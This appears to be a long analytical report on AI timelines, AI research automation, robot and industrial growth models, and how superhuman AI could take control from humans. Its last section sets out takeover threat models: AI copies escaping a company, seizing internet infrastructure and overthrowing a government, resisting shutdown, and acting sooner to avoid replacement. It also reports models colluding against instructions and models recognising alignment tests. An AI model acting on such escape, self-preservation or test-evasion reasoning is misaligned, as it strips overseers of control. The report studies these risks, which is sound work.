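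Tadepalli also doubts the size of the labour uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold rise in labour is worth nearly 11 times the compute. So if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best models. By similar reasoning, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Tadepalli suspects that the researchers would reject both statements.

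OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Those answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an acceleration in overall progress of only 10–12%. But GPT-5.2 was already good at programming, and the answers leave out whatever help it gave. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher, though not by much.

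Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This also suggests that AI assistance is not yet the main determinant of progress, since a company with weaker internal models should otherwise have fallen further behind.

Mowshowitz's forecast is between the two. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if it had not arrived by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

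### Christiano's one-year and three-year numbers

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers do not slow down to take precautions.

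The one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year assumes no slowdown. The 10% chance of takeover allows for one, so the risk at full speed is above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then at full speed, at least three in ten of the cases where developers build it within the year also end in takeover within the year. Christiano must therefore expect control to fail often, and soon after the AI becomes capable enough.

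A week earlier, Christiano had opened a series of lectures in Toronto by predicting a "high risk" of takeover within three years. By takeover he meant, as quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that people could resist them no more effectively than one person could resist the US military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. If the risk were the same every year, odds near 50% over three years would mean about 21% a year, which is consistent with his estimate of "significantly more" than 10% for the first year.

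These forecasts are judgements and are not based on a published model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member changed his mind because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, based his own forecast largely on mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He now thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps in 2027.

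In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that mathematics involves more than proof, including asking deep questions and opening new fields, which AI has so far shown little ability to do. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models better.

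He also argues that AI often progresses by combining existing ideas, which current models do very well. His example is the Transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers had already worked out how useful its central mechanism, attention, could be. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what he had described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated researchers to make that much progress in a single year. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so this means a pace multiplier of about 6. In Forethought's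 simulation, a multiplier of 3 was likely and 10 was only possible, so Patel's scenario is plausible but far from certain, even after full automation.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure of progress that models can't cheat on. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed on one narrow measure often work more generally. For example, researchers built the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple coding problems.

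Another objection is that progress depends on data, which AI can't simply invent. Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

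These replies make it more plausible that AI can come up with good research ideas. They do less to address the shortage of compute for experiments. Checking a proof takes little compute, but if AI produces a thousand promising training methods and the company has enough compute to test only fifty, the speed of AI mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of AI research. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test on small models.

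### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Kokotajlo discussed these forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in a conversation that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published in late November. The question was how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%. (In the conversation itself Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly longer period.)

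Erdil said they differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion. He means one that continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement and produces something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability.

Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and AI would soon overcome limitations such as needing far more data than people do. If each of these three steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all three would be 51%. If Erdil agreed with two of those figures but gave the acceleration only 30%, he would arrive at 19%. The two men could therefore agree on almost everything about current AI and still reach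 their different overall probabilities.

Their headline dates exaggerate the disagreement because the dates refer to different events. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a much broader milestone than AI that outperforms human experts. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be rapid progress by most standards, and both men think society needs a serious plan for it.

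The next three years may not settle the argument. If no intelligence explosion happens in that time, the evidence would favour Erdil's 20% forecast over a 50% forecast by a factor of only 1.6, because the two forecasts gave that outcome chances of 80% and 50%. Experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose could test the disputed step much sooner.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates than any of these forecasts, but those dates are quickly getting earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median one year before. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. The wording of the question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so a difference of a few years between surveys means little.

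Central estimates for the arrival of general AI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for some definitions of general AI has shrunk from about 50 years to about five as of 2025. Because markets and surveys use different definitions, their shared shift toward earlier dates is better evidence than any one date.

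Panels that forecast measurable quantities for 2025 overestimated some and underestimated others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that participants in one survey expected the best AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. The same participants underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

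Most surveys cover when AI will reach a certain level. A pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, is one of the few that cover what happens after AI takes over research. It starts from the possibility that AI agents will match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that automation could then compress many years of progress into months. Kokotajlo and Patel expect agents to match researchers on such projects much sooner, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether automation could compress progress that much.

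### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the best-documented track record. It describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 and makes many measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing actual progress with predicted progress. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

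Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, more data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors expected, so progress at 65–75% of its pace is a smaller miss than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the superintelligence it predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive in late 2028.

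The group then made the opposite mistake. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He made this change because new models' time horizons were growing faster than expected, and because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027. In November, METR's estimate implied that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the grading had found this effect well behind schedule.

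Others have also underestimated recent progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. By March, when METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a larger underestimate. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but found that they were about 20 times as long.

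The same article estimates that the time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies is only a third to a half of METR's figure, and that the gap is not widening rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate of a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, even after accounting for the higher success rate he requires. How far AI has advanced therefore depends heavily on which tasks one counts, and forecasters who focus on different tasks can all be surprised, some by faster progress than they expected and others by slower.

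Some forecasts may also have been too optimistic. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but calls it unlikely to come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had defined the prediction more precisely and made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

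Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range of dates, but they don't show that the average forecast is about right. *AI 2027* and the model that replaced it both misjudged how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the work. That speedup is still one of the hardest quantities for outsiders to measure, and the November forecasts depend on it even more than the earlier ones did. If METR is right about the size of AI's contribution, Lifland's and Halstead's August dates were probably too late. But if Tadepalli is right that the contribution is much smaller, the main reason for moving SAR into 2027 largely disappears, and the August dates become more reasonable again.

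## How fast robots and factories could multiply

The forecasts for TED-AI and superintelligence concern mental work. To surpass humans in physical output as well, AI needs machines, which take much longer to multiply than software. A company that has trained a new model can run millions of copies almost immediately. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one.

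Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. It therefore expects an *industrial explosion*, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, to start later than an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly.

### What robots can do in 2026

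More than four million robots work in industry, and China installs over half of the new ones, according to Mulgan (2026) in *Robots are questions as well as answers*. Most are arms that repeat a motion in a fixed place. They are stronger and more precise than a human arm, but engineers had to program every movement in advance because the robots could not see or reason.

General-purpose robots are much less mature. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also run robot arms and fly drones. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of manipulation tasks he thought were beyond current robots, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them. Robots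 have not yet completed the harder list he published next. Humanoids ran sprints and obstacle courses in Beijing in August 2026, but this is little evidence that they could repair an unfamiliar pump. Mulgan still sees a "gaping gap" between the promise of robots and their achievements.

Binder thinks robots mainly lack good control. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery, so machines can already do skilled physical work when a competent operator directs them. An AI able to do every remote job could be that operator. This is a good argument about what robot bodies can do, but we can't use it to predict when AI will control them as well as a person can.

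Humanoid robots have become much cheaper. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* put the cost of one at about $100,000. By August 2026, the manufacturer Unitree was selling a child-sized one for around $13,500. Production is still very small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move slowly and exactly, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made each year now.

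### Forethought's three stages

The first stage of an industrial explosion needs no new robots. AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Forethought multiplies three gains:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better planning makes whole firms about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have now.
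- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen "within a few years". That seems optimistic, because ten times the output would also require far more materials, machines and electricity, and better-organised workers can't supply those immediately.

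In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make other machines, and the network would reproduce as a whole, without any single robot having to copy itself. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but Forethought estimates that a self-reproducing network could at first double in about a year.

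The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Smaller things are generally quicker to build. In biology, for example, some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, and its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

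Fruit flies show that small, complicated things can reproduce quickly, but not that anyone could design something equally fast that also builds power stations. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories have a longer minimum doubling time, because their panels must first collect enough energy to build a second factory and a second set of panels.

### Calculating a doubling time

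One way to estimate the starting speed is to compare the value of physical capital (buildings, machines and equipment) with what that capital produces in a year. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital. If everything they made were new capital, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce as much as they already had.

This simple division ignores compounding and wear. If each new factory starts producing immediately, capital grows continuously at 2.6 / 5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in ln 2 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also needs replacing every year, the growth rate drops to 38% and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years, so the simple answer of about two years is reasonable.

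Forethought then adjusts this calculation. Building factories faster costs more, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but automated factories could run day and night. AI management might also make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Overall, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less.

As a check, Forethought estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But a growing robot population also needs new factories, which cost much more to build than to rent. Including the cost of building them raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. Forethought trusts this method less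 than its first.

The doubling time should then shrink as robots become easier to make. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production doubles about three times. 80,000 Hours uses a similar figure, a 20% fall in cost for every doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if the first doubling takes a year.

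| Doublings of the robot population before the growth rate doubles | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% shorter | 2 years |
| 3 | 21% shorter | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| The growth rate never rises | the same | 10 years |

The first row is probably too fast even on Forethought's assumptions, because its tenth doubling would take only 17 hours. In the second row, the tenth doubling would take about six and a half weeks, close to the doubling time of a rat population.

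### Binder's estimate from US industrial data

The manufacturing calculation treats food and clothing as if they were machine tools, and it leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that factories depend on. Binder's estimate of August 2026 corrects both faults. It uses the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, together with data on the equipment each industry owns.

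Binder supposes that robots and computers replace every worker while production methods stay the same. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest. Each industry has to make enough to supply the others, replace worn-out equipment and expand at the same rate as the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate. When his method is applied to the US data, output doubles roughly every year.

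Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the full calculation. The figures below are for plants that run around the clock except for normal maintenance, and each row adds another cost to the ones above it.

| Cost included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
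| More expensive mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Delays in construction and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots hardly affects growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing $30-an-hour labour, pays for itself in six weeks, and robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Most of the effort goes into construction, machinery and metals. The largest drop in the table comes from consumption, which depends on how people choose to use what the machines produce. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high.

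Binder assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers, so his estimate could easily be too slow for a world with superhuman engineers. But it also assumes that someone has already designed the robots and that AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Commenting on his series as djbinder, he acknowledged that if AI needed 1,000 times as much, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he doubts this would last long. A listener to his podcast interview with Moorhouse (2026) commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables can show how fast an automated economy would grow but not whether anyone will manage to automate it.

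### The first doubling

Even after AI could do every job, the economy would have to change what it produces before it could double every year. Today it makes mostly consumer goods and services, while in the fastest-growing mix machinery would have 16 times its present share of output. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start so small. Energy is the slowest to grow of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

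If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. If it reinvests only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

A simpler version of the model, in which investors build a fully automated sector beside the existing economy, comes closer to showing when machines would overtake humans in physical output. If investors put 13% of GDP into the automated sector, about what the US now invests in physical capital, it matches the rest of the economy in about five years. With only 0.1% of GDP, it takes about twelve. Even with heavy investment, the physical economy would take years to undergo a change that an intelligence explosion might bring to AI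 research in months.

### Energy, materials and construction time

Oil would be the first natural resource to run short. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power and batteries instead would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, or to 17 with nuclear power. Those figures use projected costs for 2030. At today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one.

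Metals are a smaller problem. As miners exhaust the best deposits, copper and zinc mines might need two or three times as much equipment for the same output, but mining is only about 1% of the economy. In Binder's calculation, rising metal costs lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

Construction time matters more because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If factories started producing an average of two years after the money was spent, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 17. Epoch AI expects this kind of delay at the start of any rapid expansion. Output of robots of all kinds has been doubling about every three years, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open.

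None of these limits would stop an industrial explosion, but their effects add up, and the first few years would be the slowest.

### Physical tasks that resist automation

A more serious objection is that machines may not learn to do all the physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) bases an economic model on the observation that perception and movement, which come easily to people, take far more computation than reasoning. The model uses a Cobb–Douglas formula like the one for labour and compute in AI research. If mental and physical work have equal weight and only people can do the physical part, a hundredfold increase in mental work raises output just tenfold. People would still earn half of all income, however much computing power the world had.

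In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates deserve little weight, because the example assumes that computing power grows 22% a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has lately grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 92 years would fall to 20. The example also assumes that the world can perform 10^22 operations in a whole year, which is roughly what Bara elsewhere assumes the world's AI chips perform in a second.

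The argument doesn't depend on those dates. If even one essential job stays with humans, the number of people who can do it eventually limits everything else. Binder replies that growth would take a long time to reach this limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of labour. At one doubling a year, growing 20-fold would take a little over four years, plus whatever time the slow start adds, which leaves that long to automate the remaining task.

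Binder's reply works well when the share of tasks that can't be automated is small. If that share were a third, production could only triple. The reply also depends on former office workers becoming competent at the hardest manual jobs, although AI could help by directing them, as in Forethought's first stage.

People who follow the field closely disagree about whether machines will ever take over the last of these jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it might never arrive. They disagree partly about today's humanoid robots and partly about tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but can't easily put into words.

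### What it would take for robots to outnumber people

In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) calculate how fast humanoid robots would have to multiply to equal humans in number by 2050. There were about 10,000 humanoids in 2025, and the United Nations projects 9.66 billion people in 2050, so the number of humanoids would have to grow 966,000-fold in 25 years. That requires growth of 73.5% every year, or a doubling every 15 months.

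For comparison, Epoch AI gives an average doubling time of three years for robot production as a whole. If the number of humanoids doubled at that rate, it would not match the number of humans until about 2085.

In their main scenario, Zaccone and colleagues assume a billion humanoids in 2050, which requires growth of 58% a year from 2025. If the scenario's trend continues after 2050, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, still fewer than the 10.2 billion people expected by then. The data behind the scenario are weak. The 2025 figure is a rough estimate, the 2050 figure comes from a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, and the path between them copies the shape of a forecast for the US alone.

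The outcome changes if robots help to build robots. To sustain their population this way, each robot must contribute to at least one replacement before it retires, or 0.1 new robots a year over an average working life of ten years. If robots began building robots in 2050 and each contributed 0.13 new robots a year on top of ordinary manufacturing, they would reach parity with humans by 2100. Parity by 2050 would require much faster growth. Robots would have to start in 2035 and add about 27% a year to their own numbers, after retirements and in addition to what human-run factories produce.

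Growth of 73.5% a year is a little slower than Binder's yearly doubling, but it would have to start now, before robots can do most of the work of making robots, and continue for 25 years. In Binder's model, the robot population reaches hundreds of millions eight years after full automation. If it stood at 300 million then and doubled every year, it would match the human population about five years later. On those assumptions, for robots to match the human population in 2050, AI and robots would have to be capable of full automation by about 2037.

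The number of humanoids is also a poor measure of physical output. It leaves out robot arms, driverless vehicles and automated cranes, which would probably do much of the work in an automated economy. Because it doesn't need sleep, a humanoid may also do more work than one person. If each did as much as six people, as in Forethought's example, at 73.5% annual growth humanoids would match human labour about three years before their number matched the human population.

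## From greater ability to taking control from humans

By the time AI outperforms experts at every kind of mental work, people may still own the data centres, command the armies and run the power stations. Even an AI system free of human control would not yet have power over humans. Estimates of how long this period could last range from months to decades, depending mainly on whether AI would need things that take time to get, such as its own factories or experience in politics, before taking control.

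### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent, because ordinary human skills would be enough if hundreds of millions of copies worked together. He counts it as defeat only if the AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

The estimate works because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. The same amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. 300 million is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy would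 also work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, because it needs no sleep.

These figures assume that such AI arrives around 2036. If it arrives sooner, its developer will probably have less computing power and so run fewer copies. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, and with that number the same division gives only 3 million copies. That fits Chan and colleagues' estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

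Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow quickly, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. The table shows how long they would take to match the world's 5 billion working-age people in number. The first growth rate is Li's figure for growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. The second adds software improvements that each year triple the number of copies the same chips can run.

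| Copies at the start | Share of working-age population | Time to parity at 4.6-fold growth a year | Time to parity with better software as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.06% | 4.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 30 million | 0.6% | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 300 million | 6% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

An intelligence explosion would shorten all these times. But people buy most new chips for their own purposes, so an AI free of human control might obtain far fewer.

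A group's size is also only loosely related to its power. A government rules many more people than it employs, so AI might not need to match the human population. But office workers greatly outnumber soldiers in most countries and would still lose a war against them. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They would be dangerous, but causing a collapse is easier than governing afterwards.

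### Speed, coordination and dependence

AI may not stay at the human level for long. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the research institute MIRI, gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is good evidence that nothing special happens at the human level, but weaker evidence about politics or war, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself.

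Coordination could be another advantage. People who want to resist a takeover have to find and persuade each other, while copies of one model start with the same knowledge and probably similar aims. Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against humans, to ask what would happen if they did. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models acted together against their developer's instructions when they broke into Hugging Face, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports.

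It is much less clear whether more capable systems would try to take power. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel pointed out that models had behaved better in Anthropic's alignment audits as the company used more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt replied that the models probably recognise most of the tests. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme, and thought this had roughly happened, except that bad behaviour had recently become more common. He can also imagine AI that is well aligned by the time it automates research and then makes its successors even better aligned. In that case, AI could remain far more capable than humans indefinitely without taking control.

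The usual reply to these worries is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AI systems to find some way to protect itself. The threat of a shutdown also becomes less credible as institutions come to depend on AI. A company can turn off a chatbot with little disruption, but a country whose payments, hospitals and power grid all run on AI would do itself great damage by turning it off. This dependence takes years to develop, so an AI that escaped human control early would benefit from it much less than one that escaped late.

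### Christiano's scenario

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines a scenario that Christiano described in November 2026. AI agents inside a leading company gain effective control of it and escape. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet, and finally they overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6–12 months. That period includes developing the AI, so the time between AI surpassing human ability and taking control would be a few months at most, with no need for years of adoption.

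The scenario depends heavily on a fast takeoff to produce enough copies of the AI. Going from 3 million copies to 3 billion within a year would be a thousandfold increase. At Li's rate, new chips would supply less than a fivefold increase, so software would have to become over 200 times as efficient unless the AI obtained many more chips than its developer had. Fewer copies might be enough if each were far more capable than a person.

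Christiano's main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into AI research. He also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He does not claim to know when AI will be able to overthrow the government, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether that is three, six or twelve months away. He puts the chance of a takeover within the year at around 10%, so he does not expect one that soon.

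Kokotajlo expects this to take a little longer. He told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI will probably be "running the show in a couple years". If companies fully automate AI research in 2027, as he expects, that leaves one to two years for both the takeoff and the takeover.

### Practice in the real world

Both forecasts assume that AI can turn ability on a computer into influence over people and institutions. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to doubt this in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a similar concern when asked what would most likely explain the lack of a superintelligence explosion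 by 2036. He suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still never cross the gap between simulation and reality, as Zhang Yaqi reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

Patel put a version of this objection to Greenblatt. Developers can turn a programming problem into an exercise that a model repeats thousands of times, but they can't do the same with negotiating a trade deal or running a business for a year. They may therefore struggle even to tell whether a new model is good at such things.

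According to Patel, Christiano thinks the gap matters less. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, and that superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience. If that is right, AI wouldn't need to master politics before it began acting in the outside world. It would still need time to learn there, though, and people might notice its early mistakes.

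Greenblatt replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects skills from a wide variety of training exercises to carry over to unfamiliar work. He thinks developers could check this with real tasks that last a few days. He added that AI could transform the world without political skill if it were good enough at designing chips, running factories and building robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns and not needing to win over Parliament.

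The comparison is a strong argument that AI could eventually prevail, but it implies a longer interval between surpassing humans and taking control from them. If AI gains power through superior hardware, like the steamships, instead of political skill, it has to wait for that hardware to be built. On Binder's figures, the physical economy takes years to expand even after machines can do every job.

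AI also can't rehearse a takeover in the real world, because a failed attempt would alert everyone. An AI unsure of success might therefore wait until its advantage was overwhelming, but it might act sooner if it expected its developer to replace it with a model that had different aims. So even if we knew when AI became capable of taking power, we couldn't infer when it would try.

### Dependence on human supply chains

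People make the chips AI runs on, maintain the buildings that house them, and repair the power stations that supply their electricity. If AI harmed these workers or lost their cooperation, it would eventually stop running.

But AI could hold power over people while still needing them, just as governments depend on the farmers and engineers they rule. A takeover in Christiano's sense doesn't require AI to manage without human labour. Needing workers would give AI a strong reason to keep them alive. It would also give the workers bargaining power, though how much would depend on whether they acted together. The staff of one power station could cause a local blackout. Staff at all of a country's power stations could shut down its data centres, but they would also cut off power to their own homes.

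Kokotajlo thinks the dependence could end fairly quickly. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he imagines converting car factories to make robots, as governments did with civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligent AI in a data centre would control the robots' movements. Before that, it could coach unskilled workers by phone, much as in Forethought's first stage. He sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, and he expects enormous pressure to do it because whoever built such an economy first would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages.

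On this account, people would already have built the machines that make them dispensable before any takeover. Factory conversion might shorten the slow first years of an industrial explosion, but the explosion would still need mines, power stations and chip factories, which would take years to expand. AI could therefore perhaps take political control within months of surpassing humans, but it would probably need human labour for several more years.

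### Rival AI systems and governments

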